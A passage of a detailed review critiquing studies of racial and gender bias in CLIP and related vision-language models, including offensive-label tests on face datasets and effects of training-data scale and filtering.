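Here s is the cosine similarity, and t and b are learned numbers. Training treats every pairing of a picture and a caption as a yes-or-no question, and the answer is "yes" only when the caption belongs to the picture. Because the vast majority of answers are "no", Zhai and colleagues start b at −10, which makes most scores low from the beginning.

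All of a picture's scores can therefore be close to zero. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model performance is not adequate*, the user talrejanikhil complained that a picture of a cat had scored 0.0263% for "cat" and even less for four other animals. Someone explained in reply that the picture showed a cat printed on a box, which "cat" alone described badly. In a related discussion, *Very flat output?*, started by Moghrua, someone tried more exact labels on such a picture. "A cat on a catfood box" scored 2.4% and "a catfood box" scored 35.1%.

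If the only labels for a photograph of a person were "thief" and "criminal", low scores for both would be the right result. But users can easily undo this by applying a softmax or adjusting b to suit the task, as the replies on the forum recommend. Rescaling talrejanikhil's five scores to add up to 100% gives "cat" about 98%. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes a softmax over all the labels as the typical way to classify pictures with SigLIP, although the sample code on Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation page applies the sigmoid to each label separately.

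Adjusting b takes one line of code, which a participant in Moghrua's thread posted. Raising b raises the scores of all labels and leaves their order unchanged. An increase of about 8.2 would lift a score of 0.0263% to 50%, whether the label is "criminal" or "cat". Adjusting b is reasonable because the scores are not tuned to any particular task, but it means that the person who runs the model decides how strong a match must be before the system returns a label.

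With t and b fixed, SigLIP's sigmoid score rises and falls with the cosine similarity, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other, and any advantage over CLIP has to come from training. Miller and colleagues tested SigLIP at a threshold that kept 95% of its correct answers. Of the answers it accepted, 52% were correct, compared with 43% with no threshold. CLIP's figure at the same setting was 46%, and SigLIP did better partly because it was more accurate to begin with. Miller and colleagues judged none of the methods they tried, including the random strings, reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

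### Testing pairs of texts

Because the similarity between a photograph and a label is fixed, adding or removing other labels does not change whether "criminal" outranks "Latino man" on that photograph. A developer can therefore compare labels in pairs and work out the top label for any list made from them. OpenAI's 21 labels form 210 pairs but about two million possible label sets. For 10,000 photographs, a developer can cover all of these sets by computing 210,000 similarities, one for each label on each photograph. If OpenAI had published these similarities, readers could have calculated the harmful label rate for any selection from the list, including one without "suspicious person".

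Such a test could show how often an insult outranks every ordinary description on the list, and for which groups of people. With raw similarities or sigmoid scores, a developer could also look for offensive texts that match faces strongly regardless of the other labels.

The number of possible texts, however, is unlimited, so a user can always type one that the developer has not tested, no matter how many the developer adds to the test. A test of "thief" and "criminal" does not cover "crook", "shoplifter" or "a man who has just left prison", or the same words in another template or language.

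## Tests with hundreds or a thousand labels

Two studies from 2024 tested many more labels than OpenAI's 21. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues had CLIP choose among 1,002 labels, nearly all of them objects and animals. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues tried 374 words, such as "felon" and "bossy", which they picked because the words could stereotype people.

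### The ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face"

Hazirbas and colleagues at Meta used the company's two Casual Conversations datasets of short videos. The first covers 3,011 people in five US cities, and the second covers 5,567 people in seven countries. They cropped 45,116 face pictures from the first and 26,358 from the second. The figures below come from the second dataset.

The people in the videos stated their own age and gender, whereas crowd workers had guessed both for FairFace. Hazirbas and colleagues also list skin tone as self-provided, but *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) points out that both datasets rely on outside annotators for it. One of the scales used, the Fitzpatrick scale, has six types based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced the first dataset, acknowledges doubts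 about the scale's reliability and says it works less well for people with darker skin.

Hazirbas and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet categories plus "people" and "face" as labels. They took the five highest-ranked labels for each picture and counted the result as harmful if at least three of them were on a list of 20. The list contains 18 labels for monkeys and apes, plus "pig" and "cockroach", but no crime-related labels.

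The harmful label rate was 72.9% for the darkest skin type and 21.6% for the lightest. For BLIP-2, a newer model that also learned to write captions, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%.

The results for gender and age depended on the model. CLIP ViT-B/32 had a rate of 57.5% for cis women (women who are not transgender) and 27.5% for cis men, while BLIP-2 had a rate of 33.6% for cis women and 45.7% for cis men. The CLIP models had higher rates for middle-aged and older people, and BLIP-2 had higher rates for younger adults.

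Hazirbas and colleagues summarise the skin-tone result as "4-7x", but the rates they print give ratios of 3.4 and 6.6. The 3.4 comes from rates of 72.9% and 21.6%, and the paper does not make clear whether these are averages over all four models tested, including BLIP-2. If they are, the three CLIP models would average about 82% and 27%, a ratio of 3.1, which could explain why the paper elsewhere puts CLIP's ratio at 3.

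They also conclude that BLIP-2 has a worse disparity than CLIP, although it does better on standard tests. BLIP-2's ratio is worse, but its gap in percentage points is smaller (38 against 51), and its rate for the darkest skin type is much lower. On these figures, people with the darkest skin would fare better with BLIP-2.

### Three monkeys behind "people" and "face"

The 72.9% is not the share of people CLIP would label as animals if it returned only one label per person. The table shows two invented rankings.

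| Rank | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "face" | "gorilla" |
| 2 | "people" | "face" |
| 3 | "titi" | "people" |
| 4 | "langur" | "sweatshirt" |
| 5 | "guenon" | "sunglasses" |
| Counts as harmful | Yes | No |

A single-label classifier would return "face" for the first photograph, which is correct, and "gorilla" for the second. The top-five rule counts only the first as harmful.

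Rankings like the first are probably common. There are only two general labels for people, so at least three of the top five must be other labels. Of the things those other labels name, monkeys and apes have the most human-looking faces. Their names also have similar meanings, so if one ranks high, others are likely to as well.

The rates therefore depend heavily on the list. If "gorilla" and "pig" had been the only harmful labels, the rate would have been zero for everyone, because no picture could have had three of them. As with "child" in OpenAI's test, adding more labels for people, such as "man" or "grandmother", could only have lowered the rate. Five labels picked at random would include three harmful ones about once in 15,000 pictures, so CLIP matches faces with monkeys far more closely than with most objects. But the rates do not show how often it would rank a monkey above a good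 description of the person.

Some of the labels are also ambiguous. "Titi", the name of a small South American monkey, comes first in the paper's chart of the harmful labels that CLIP ViT-L/14 assigned most often. It is also a nickname in French and Spanish. If the word mainly refers to people in web captions, some of these matches may be unrelated to monkeys.

*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) introduced the scheme that Hazirbas and colleagues adapted, and its original rule was stricter. One harmful label in the top five was enough if its score passed a threshold, so both invented photographs could count. The original list of harmful labels also included "snake", "rat" and "prison". "Dog" counted as harmful on cropped faces but not on everyday photographs, where the person might be holding a dog.

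### Whether the skin-tone gap holds up

An unsuitable list of labels can raise the rate for everyone. Since the same list applies to all groups, it does not create a gap between skin tones by itself, but it can exaggerate one. With 18 similar labels ranked close together, a small rise in similarity could move several of them into the top five at once.

Top-label rates would give a clearer answer, but Hazirbas and colleagues only chart them in an appendix, without giving the numbers or discussing them. All their published skin-tone numbers use the top-five rule, so the size of the gap under ordinary single-label classification remains uncertain.

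OpenAI's test used top labels, different photographs and 14 labels for people, and CLIP still gave non-human labels to Black faces far more often than to White ones. The four models that Hazirbas and colleagues tested also agreed on the direction of the gap for skin tone, though not for gender or age. The evidence that darker-skinned people get more of these labels is therefore fairly good, but the "4-7x" figure comes from one list of labels and one scoring rule.

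Lighting could explain part of the gap. Gorillas and chimpanzees are dark, so a dim video may resemble a photograph of one, and people in different countries may have used different cameras and rooms. Hazirbas and colleagues found that 245 people had a harmful result in every one of their videos, so the cause is not just an unlucky frame, but each person may have used the same room or camera repeatedly. They show sample frames in response to this concern, but they do not report rates for people filmed in similar light. They could have made this comparison, because the first dataset records which videos have low lighting. The label would be just as insulting if lighting were the cause, but knowing the cause would help a developer find a remedy.

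### Model size and face masks

The harmful label rate showed no consistent trend across the three CLIP models. When Hazirbas and colleagues weighted each harmful result by the average softmax score of its top five labels, the larger models did worse, because they were more confident. However, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have about the same number of parameters, so only one of the three models is substantially larger.

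Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, examined 194 models and found 26 comparisons in which only model size differed. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them. But on a test of whether celebrities had blonde hair, accuracy for the worst-classified group, typically blonde men, was lower with the larger model in 16 of the 26. Although the study did not test insults, it gives another reason not to expect a larger model to treat groups more equally.

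BLIP-2's harmful labels had lower confidence scores than CLIP's, but the comparison is weak. These softmax scores depend on a scale, the number by which the software multiplies the similarities, and the formula that Hazirbas and colleagues print doesn't include one. The difference may come from the models' scales rather than from how well the labels fit.

Face masks greatly reduced the harmful label rate in all four models. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the mouth and nose when they match a face with a harmful label. A simpler explanation is that ImageNet has the categories "mask", "gas mask", "ski mask" and "oxygen mask", and a picture cannot count as harmful if three of these reach the top five. Glasses also lowered the rate, and the label set contains both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beards lowered it too, although ImageNet has no label for them. Most people with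 beards are men, for whom the CLIP models had lower rates anyway. Repeating the test without the labels for masks and glasses would help separate these explanations.

### So-B-IT: 374 words for stereotypes

Hamidieh and colleagues' list, So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), groups words under headings such as criminal justice, occupation, religion and appearance. They began with word lists from earlier research, then asked GPT-3.5, a language model, for more and kept about 40% of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the selection has a Western slant.

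They put each word into a short text, such as "a photo of a bossy person", and compared it with the faces in FairFace. Their measure of how strongly a text c is associated with a group G is

association(c, G) = ( average similarity of c to faces in G − average similarity of c to all other faces ) / standard deviation of the similarity of c to all faces

A score of 0 means that the text fits the group no better than it fits everyone else. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random face from the group would fit the text better than a random face from outside it about 77% of the time at a score of 1.05, and about 60% of the time at 0.37.

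The table gives the strongest words for five groups in OpenCLIP, an openly developed version of CLIP, under two of the headings.

| Group in FairFace | Criminal justice | Portrayal in media |
|---|---|---|
| White | "psychopath" (0.32) | "sassy" (0.52) |
| Black | "felon" (0.37) | "ghetto" (0.42) |
| Latino | "gang-related" (0.20) | "immigrant" (0.28) |
| Middle Eastern | "terrorist" (1.05) | "barbaric" (0.32) |
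| East Asian | "abnormal" (0.40) | "oriental" (1.14) |

For Indian faces, the strongest words were "fraud" and "tribal". The strongest word for behaviour was "ambitious" for men and "bossy" for women.

Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 100 faces that best matched each text. For "homemaker", more than half were of Indian women, who make up about 7% of the dataset. Auditing race and gender separately would have missed the size of this combined effect. For almost all the words about behaviour, few of the 100 faces were of Black or Latino people. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a system built on OpenCLIP might therefore leave these groups out of many ordinary descriptions.

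The audit tested four models. One was a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. It showed the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias.

This method scores each word by itself, so it avoids the main problem with the ImageNet test, where near-synonyms can displace a good description. It could also help explain why OpenAI found the highest rate of crime-related labels for White faces, but the main results are not enough to do so because they give only the strongest word for each group.

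The scores are relative, however. Some faces always fit "felon" better than others, even if the word fits all of them badly, so a high score does not mean that "felon" would be anyone's top label. In an appendix, Hamidieh and colleagues propose checking this by comparing how well a word fits the best-matching faces with how well each of the 10,000 most common English words fits them.

The published list also differs from the one behind the results. It has nine headings, although the paper's abstract mentions ten. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which applies So-B-IT's crime words to training captions, also reports nine. The published list lacks "oriental" and "abnormal", both of which appear in the table above, so anyone who repeats the test with it will miss some of the most striking results.

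### How much of an unlimited vocabulary a list can cover

Neither list covers all seven of OpenAI's offensive labels. The ImageNet test includes "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and So-B-IT includes "thief" and "criminal". Neither includes "animal" or "suspicious person". So-B-IT has no animal labels, so a model could do well on it and still label Black people as apes.

A developer can learn a lot about an unlimited vocabulary from a random sample. If a developer tested 374 labels drawn at random from everything that users type and found no harm, the developer could be 95% confident that less than about 0.8% of typed labels cause harm. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials. So-B-IT does not support such an estimate, because Hamidieh and colleagues chose words that seemed likely to cause harm. ImageNet's categories are not a sample of what users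 type about people either. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer cannot draw a random sample, because the labels never leave those computers.

Hand-picked lists can also miss the worst cases. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* automatically searched WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and found three words that, when added as labels, reduced accuracy on a set of small pictures by 52.7 percentage points. The search didn't target insults, but a similar one could look for words that the classifier matches unusually strongly with images of one group of people.

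The 10,000 most common English words form 100 million two-word phrases. A company could compare all of them with 10,000 faces at modest cost, but somebody would still have to decide which phrases are offensive, and about whom.

### Generating test labels automatically

Language models can generate candidate labels. *Open-DeBias* (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash captions of everyday photographs and used it to list about nine kinds of bias that might be relevant to each caption, with a set of labels for each kind. The resulting test covers 52 categories of bias. It is for language models that answer questions, but the same method could produce labels to try on CLIP.

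*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) automates a different part of the work, the search for features of the pictures that the model associates with the user's text. A captioning model describes every picture, and a language model extracts terms such as "smiling" or "Asian man" from the captions. The program then compares how often each term occurs among the pictures that best match the text and among all the pictures.

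When the model AIMv2 matched FairFace photographs to the text "person", "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common among the best matches than overall, and "Asian man" was 16.9 points more common. Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of faces, and 14 of the 15 shifts they could compare, across several models, went in the same direction.

The model that writes the captions may itself be biased. Suppose it mentions a feature in a share α of the pictures that have it and, by mistake, in a share β of those that do not. Parent and colleagues show that, on average,

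measured shift = (α − β) × true shift

so the direction is right whenever α is larger than β. This assumes that α and β are the same for the best matches as for the other pictures. The assumption could fail if both models learned the same stereotype from the web. For example, the captioning model might write "angry" mainly on the faces that CLIP matches with "criminal", whatever their expressions. Parent and colleagues did get similar results with three captioning models, but all three might share a stereotype.

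SPELUNKA could show a developer which faces a model matches with "suspicious person", but the developer has to think of that phrase first. Parent and colleagues also say that their method does not assess whether an association is harmful.

A developer could combine the two approaches by having a language model propose thousands of labels, measuring how strongly each is associated with each group, and asking people to read only the labels with the strongest associations. Many of these would be accurate descriptions, such as "a man with a beard" for men, and reviewers would have to separate them from labels like "terrorist". The language model might also leave out slurs, since developers often train such models to avoid them.

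## The same offensive labels on models trained with more data

Researchers have also used OpenAI's seven offensive labels to compare models. If the photographs and labels stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the models. Developers already train on ever larger collections of captioned pictures to raise accuracy, so it would be convenient if more data also made models match faces with these labels less strongly.

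In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) reported instead that the model trained on more data labeled far more Black people as criminals. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested more models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* and found that training on more data could either increase or decrease how often this happened.

### 597 portraits and eight labels

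Both studies used the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised portraits of 597 people (197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino). They all wear the same grey T-shirt in front of a plain white background, so clothing and background cannot explain a gap between these groups, as they might in FairFace. Birhane and colleagues chose the pictures with neutral expressions. The people photographed consented, were paid, and reported their own race and gender from a fixed list of options.

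The standardised photographs may themselves affect the results. A neutral face in front of a blank wall looks rather like a police photograph, and a model trained on web pictures could have learned to associate that kind of picture with crime. Neither study tests for this. The database also records facial measurements, and in preliminary checks Birhane and colleagues found that the match with "criminal" correlated strongly with the width of a face relative to its height and with prominent cheekbones. They warn that this resembles physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces.

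The label set consisted of OpenAI's seven offensive labels plus "human being", each in the template "A photo of a ...". Only one of the eight labels was an ordinary description, compared with 14 of 21 in OpenAI's test, so picking at random would give an offensive label 87.5% of the time. The rates are therefore useful for comparing these models with each other, but not with OpenAI's 2021 figures. None of the eight labels names a race, so a poor match between White faces and the word "White" cannot distort the results.

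The models came from OpenCLIP, which offers the same architectures (network designs) trained on each of two public datasets of captioned web images. LAION-400M has 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-2B has 2.3 billion pairs with English captions.

### The 2023 comparison

The first study compared three versions of ViT-L/14, the architecture that OpenAI had tested. The percentage for each label is the share of portraits for which it was the top label.

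| Training data | "Human being", all portraits | "Criminal", Black women | "Criminal", Black men | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% | 75.3% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% | 75.4% |

With the larger dataset, LAION-2B, the share of people labelled "human being" halved, so the harmful label rate rose from 81.4% to 90.6%. The share labelled "criminal" almost doubled for Black women and rose more than fivefold for Black men. Accuracy improved by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, so a developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would have preferred the model trained on LAION-2B.

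Birhane and colleagues also show portraits of four Black people whose cosine similarity to "A photo of a criminal" rose above 0.28 when the model was trained on the larger dataset. LAION used 0.28 as its cut-off for deciding which image-caption pairs to keep. A dataset builder who filtered with the new model and the same cut-off would therefore have kept these portraits with that caption. This suggests how a bad pairing could pass from one model to the next, but it rests on four selected examples, and similarities from different models are not on quite the same scale.

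### Fourteen models, three comparisons

The 2024 study's count of 14 models overstates the evidence, because some are saved versions (checkpoints) from the same training run, one pass through the data apart. Only three architectures were available in versions trained on both LAION-400M and LAION-2B: ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, with about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L/14, with 428 million. The table gives the share of each group with "criminal" as the top label, first with LAION-400M and then with LAION-2B.

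| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
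| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

The 2024 paper's abstract gives the results for Black and Latino men as increases of 65% and 69% in the larger ViT-L models and decreases of 20% and 47% in the smaller ViT-B models. These figures are percentage points. A rise from 12% to 77% is 65 points, but it makes the label more than six times as common. The two decreases are for ViT-B/32 only. In ViT-B/16, the rates fell by about 40 and 46 points.

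The claim that more data makes the bias worse therefore holds for "criminal" in only one of the three architectures, apart from White women in ViT-B/16. The highest rate in the table, 99% of Black men, comes from a small model trained on the smaller dataset. Because the study includes only one large architecture, it can't show whether the effect reversed because of model size or something else about those training runs.

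The differences between groups were more consistent across models than the effect of training data. In all six models or groups of checkpoints, Black men were labelled "criminal" more often than any other group of men, and Black women more often than any other group of women. Birhane and colleagues say that Black and Latino people always ranked above the other two groups, but in their chart, ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M gave White people the label more often than Latino people.

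In OpenAI's test, White faces had the highest rate of crime-related labels. Weak "White" labels may have inflated that rate, which would explain the reversal here, since this list has no race labels. This evidence is only suggestive because the portraits and most of the models are different, and the table covers just one of the three crime-related labels.

### From "suspicious person" to "criminal"

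Another chart in the 2024 paper shows the change for every label, in percentage points, from LAION-400M to LAION-2B. It changes how the large increases in ViT-L/14 should be interpreted.

| Group | "Human being" | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +1 | +63 | −65 |
| Latino men | +6 | +69 | −75 |
| White men | −2 | +54 | −52 |
| Asian men | +50 | +29 | −79 |
| Black women | −15 | +20 | −5 |
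| Latina women | −41 | +36 | +5 |
| White women | −56 | +21 | +34 |
| Asian women | +11 | +7 | −18 |

(The 63 for Black men differs from the 65 above because the earlier chart apparently averages two LAION-400M checkpoints.)

Most of the Black men whom the second model labelled "criminal" already had an offensive label from the first. "Criminal" largely replaced "suspicious person", and the harmful label rate for Black men fell by about one point. An audit that counted only "criminal" would therefore show a large increase even though the total for crime-related labels didn't change. "Criminal" is arguably the worse insult, so the shift still matters, but it doesn't mean that the larger dataset led the model to give offensive labels to many more Black men.

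The rise in the harmful label rate came from portraits of women. In the 2023 study, the number of portraits labelled "human being" fell from 111 to 56, and the changes in the second chart add up to that loss of 55. The number fell by a net 50 for White women, 23 for Latina women and 16 for Black women, and rose by 26 for Asian men. The 2023 paper describes a shift from "human being" to "criminal", especially for Black women and men, but the later chart shows no such shift in top labels for Black men.

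The same numbers imply a racial gap that neither paper mentions. When trained on LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 must have labelled at least 50 of the 90 White women "human being", because 50 fewer got that label when it was trained on the larger dataset. Similar reasoning for the other groups shows that at most 36 of the 111 portraits with that label were of Black women, of whom there are 104. So at least 56% of White women got the one inoffensive label, compared with at most 35% of Black women. With the larger dataset, most of those White women no longer got it.

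In the two smaller architectures, the label "human being" became more common for all eight groups, by 3 to 65 points. More data also reduced the rate of harmful labels in these architectures for every group, even White women, whom ViT-B/16 labelled "criminal" more often.

The charts also help resolve two contradictions in the paper's text. Birhane and colleagues write that scores for the non-human labels were close to zero in every model, but also that the models gave people these labels instead of "human being". The first statement fits the charts, in which no non-human label changes by more than two points for any group. So the abstract's claim that more data reduced the ape labels describes a very small effect. They also write that "human being" became more common with more data for all races and genders, but then that it became less common in ViT-L/14. The first statement holds only for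 the smaller architectures.

### Whether other choices would reverse the findings

Birhane and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. In both papers they concede that the models' brittleness "allows for trivially flipping the results" by changing the labels, replacing "human being" with a synonym, or using another template or architecture. The 2023 paper gives ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 as examples of such architectures, and the 2024 results for those two did go in the opposite direction.

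The researchers reply that they used the usual template, copied the sample code from the official pages and chose an easy, tightly controlled set of portraits, and still found it hard to avoid a harmful effect of more data. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that they searched for the worst result. Their use of the sample code also matters in practice, because many users will copy it too.

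The reply is a weaker answer to the question of what more data does in general. The same standard recipe gave opposite results for the smaller architectures, yet the 2024 paper repeats the reply almost unchanged. The label list was also not standard, because "human being" had been added to it. People rarely caption a photograph "a photo of a human being", and "man", "woman" or "person" might have competed better with "criminal". Adding these words could have lowered the rates of offensive labels but not raised them, because an extra inoffensive label can never increase the number of offensive ones assigned. It is unknown whether adding them would have changed the ranking of the two datasets.

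LAION-2B also differs from LAION-400M in more than size. LAION lowered the similarity cut-off for accepting an image-text pair from 0.30 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues found a slightly higher share of hateful captions in the larger set. The large model trained on LAION-2B also trained for longer. Its file name indicates that it was shown 32 billion images, counting repeats, whereas 32 passes through LAION-400M make about 13 billion. Birhane and colleagues accept that batch size and the number of passes probably influenced the results. Their statement that the harm "could be directly attributed to dataset scaling" is too strong, because the experiment changed several things at once.

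### DataComp's separate tests for crime and animals

*DataComp* repeated OpenAI's test on FairFace with two of its own largest models, but split the test into two tasks. In both, the models compared each face with labels naming a race and a gender, along with the three crime-related labels in one task and the four non-human labels in the other.

The first model was trained on a filtered part of DataComp's web pictures, in which software had blurred the faces it detected. The second was also trained on pictures from outside sources, in which faces were not blurred. The table gives the share of faces whose top label was crime-related.

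| Group in FairFace | Filtered collection only | With outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 8.6% | 30.9% |

Neither model gave non-human labels to more than 0.1% of any racial group's faces in FairFace, whereas OpenAI's model had given them to 14.4% of Black faces.

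Removing labels from a list can never lower the number of images assigned to the labels that remain, so splitting the task did not cause this result. A combined test would also have found crime rates of 0.1% or less. The rates are therefore comparable with those from OpenAI's combined test, apart from any differences in template or wording.

Both models learned from far more pairs than OpenAI's, as did the LAION-2B models in the Birhane studies, which also gave almost no non-human labels. But the models trained on LAION-400M, which is the same size as OpenAI's dataset, didn't give them either, so the amount of data can't fully explain the difference. OpenAI's high rate may be partly due to the particular images in its dataset. A low rate also doesn't prove that the association is gone, since "gorilla" could still rank second.

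Adding outside sources to the training data raised the rate of crime-related labels for five of the seven groups. The rate quadrupled for Black faces and rose from 8.6% to 30.9% for East Asian faces, but fell for White faces. Results on UTKFace, a second dataset of faces, followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the rate rising from 6.8% to 12.8% for Black faces and falling from 16.1% to 10.8% for White faces.

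One possible reason is that the model with outside sources was worse at matching faces with race labels. It separated White from non-White faces in FairFace with 76.5% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the other model. As with White faces in OpenAI's test, some of the increase could come from weak race labels rather than a stronger link with crime.

### Model size, data size and data source

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the effects of model size, the amount of training data and its source. They compared two model sizes, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, using OpenAI's versions and OpenCLIP's versions trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. Their photographs came from FairFace and from PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories.

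Their main measure is skew, a relative gap between two groups. If a label goes to a share a of one group and a smaller share b of another,

skew = ( a − b ) / b

For race, they average this measure over all pairs of groups. The measure is very sensitive to the gap between rates when b is small. A four-point gap gives a skew of 4 when the rates are 5% and 1%, but 0.4 when they are 14% and 10%. The table therefore also includes the share of all photographs given a crime-related label. Each entry gives the value for LAION-400M, then the value for LAION-2B.

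| Model and photographs | Racial skew | Gender skew | Crime-related labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 1.64 → 1.30 | 0.45 → 1.07 | 6% → 5% |
| ViT-B/32, PATA | 0.69 → 1.34 | 1.86 → 1.98 | 8% → 7% |
| ViT-L/14, FairFace | 2.76 → 4.02 | 2.18 → 2.65 | 3% → 3% |
| ViT-L/14, PATA | 2.18 → 4.64 | 3.10 → 1.24 | 8% → 7% |

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset increased bias. On the crime-related labels, racial skew and gender skew each rose in three of four comparisons, but the labels did not become more common in any of them.

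Using ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, Al Sahili and colleagues found crime-related labels on 3% of FairFace photographs, while Birhane and colleagues found "criminal" alone on 77% of their portraits of Black men. The architecture and training data are the same, so the labels and photographs must account for most of the difference. It is hard to say which labels were responsible. Al Sahili and colleagues mention only crime-related and non-human labels, but then every picture would have received one or the other, so their list must also have contained ordinary labels.

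The larger model had a higher racial skew on the crime-related labels in five of six comparisons. The effect of model size on how often these labels were given depended on the source of the training data. OpenAI's larger model gave them to 13% of FairFace photographs and its smaller one to 8%, while the larger LAION models gave them less often than the smaller ones, or equally often.

According to the paper's summary, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's, at equal size, reduces gender skew and increases racial skew, but the paper's numbers for the crime-related labels show roughly the opposite. Gender skew was higher with LAION's data in three of four comparisons, and racial skew was lower in three of four. A second table in the paper also repeats OpenAI's figures on model size in the rows for OpenCLIP. The finding that the source of the data makes a difference still holds, but the direction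 given in the summary is unreliable for these labels.

### Filtering, and encoders from 2025

A much larger comparison, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), covered 131 models trained on 26 datasets. It measured how much closer one group's pictures or names lay to pleasant words and images than another group's did. The choice of dataset best predicted these differences, and the architecture mattered little.

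They also found that datasets filtered by methods meant to raise accuracy tended to produce more bias. This makes sense if the filters keep the image-caption pairs that an existing model scores as the best matches. Such filters would remove noise but keep any stereotyped captions that the existing model scores highly.

Sarridis and colleagues tested how well models could tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object were misleading. Among datasets of about 2 billion pairs, models trained on a carefully filtered one were right 78.7% of the time for the group they classified worst, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered one. Models trained on larger datasets also did better. A model can get better at ignoring a cow beside a car while it learns more firmly which faces people describe in unpleasant terms, so these results are compatible with the previous finding even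 though they seem to show the opposite.

Learning to apply "criminal" resembles the second kind of learning, since a portrait doesn't show whether someone is a criminal. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied 43 CLIP models and found that human-like impressions of invisible traits, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in those trained on the largest dataset. This fits the increase in "criminal" predictions from ViT-L/14, but not the decrease from the smaller architectures.

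Training on less data does not necessarily reduce bias. *FairDeDup* (2024) compares models trained on LAION-400M with and without near-duplicate pictures. Removing the duplicates strengthened some biases and weakened others.

Some of this work covers encoders released in 2025. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audited four multilingual models, including SigLIP 2, for race and gender bias in ten languages, and its results contradicted the expectation that multilingual training would reduce such bias. In the car test by Sarridis and colleagues, the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 73.6% on its worst group and a large MetaCLIP 2 model 31.2%, while a model from the older SigLIP family scored 86.4%. All three had similar accuracy on ImageNet, so a recent model with good general accuracy can still perform unevenly across groups. The car test doesn't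 measure how often these newer models would choose "criminal" over "human being" for a face. Their weights are public, so anyone with the 597 portraits and eight labels from the 2023 test could run it on them.

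## Where the link between faces and crime words comes from

CLIP learns from captions, so the simplest explanation for its crime labels is that crime words appear on web pages beside pictures of some groups more often than others. OpenAI has not released the captions it used. LAION-400M, the training data for several of the OpenCLIP models in the "criminal" test, is public but does not record who appears in the pictures.

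### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues filled this gap with software in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. An object detector drew boxes around 276 million people. The researchers discarded any box under 30 pixels wide or high, because gender is hard to judge in such a small picture, which left about 200 million. One classifier then assigned each person a perceived gender, and another assigned one of seven racial groups. Both classifiers also had an "unclear" label.

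The training data for the classifiers came from samples of several million people, labeled by three AI models that can interpret pictures. With few exceptions, a case was kept only if all three models agreed. For race, their answer also had to match a word in the caption, such as the name of a country.

Two people then labelled 648 of the pictures by hand. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

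κ = ( observed agreement − agreement expected by chance ) / ( 1 − agreement expected by chance )

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On race, the classifier agreed with the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654. That is a modest standard, because the people often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. On gender, neither the people nor the classifier confused men with women, and the disagreements were about pictures that someone considered unclear or mixed.

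### Crime words in the captions

Girrbach and colleagues searched the original captions for 63 crime words, including "criminal", "thief" and "terrorist". They based the list on the crime words in So-B-IT. The table shows how far each group's share of the pictures captioned with these words differs from its share of the data.

| Group | Difference from the group's share of the data |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
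| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
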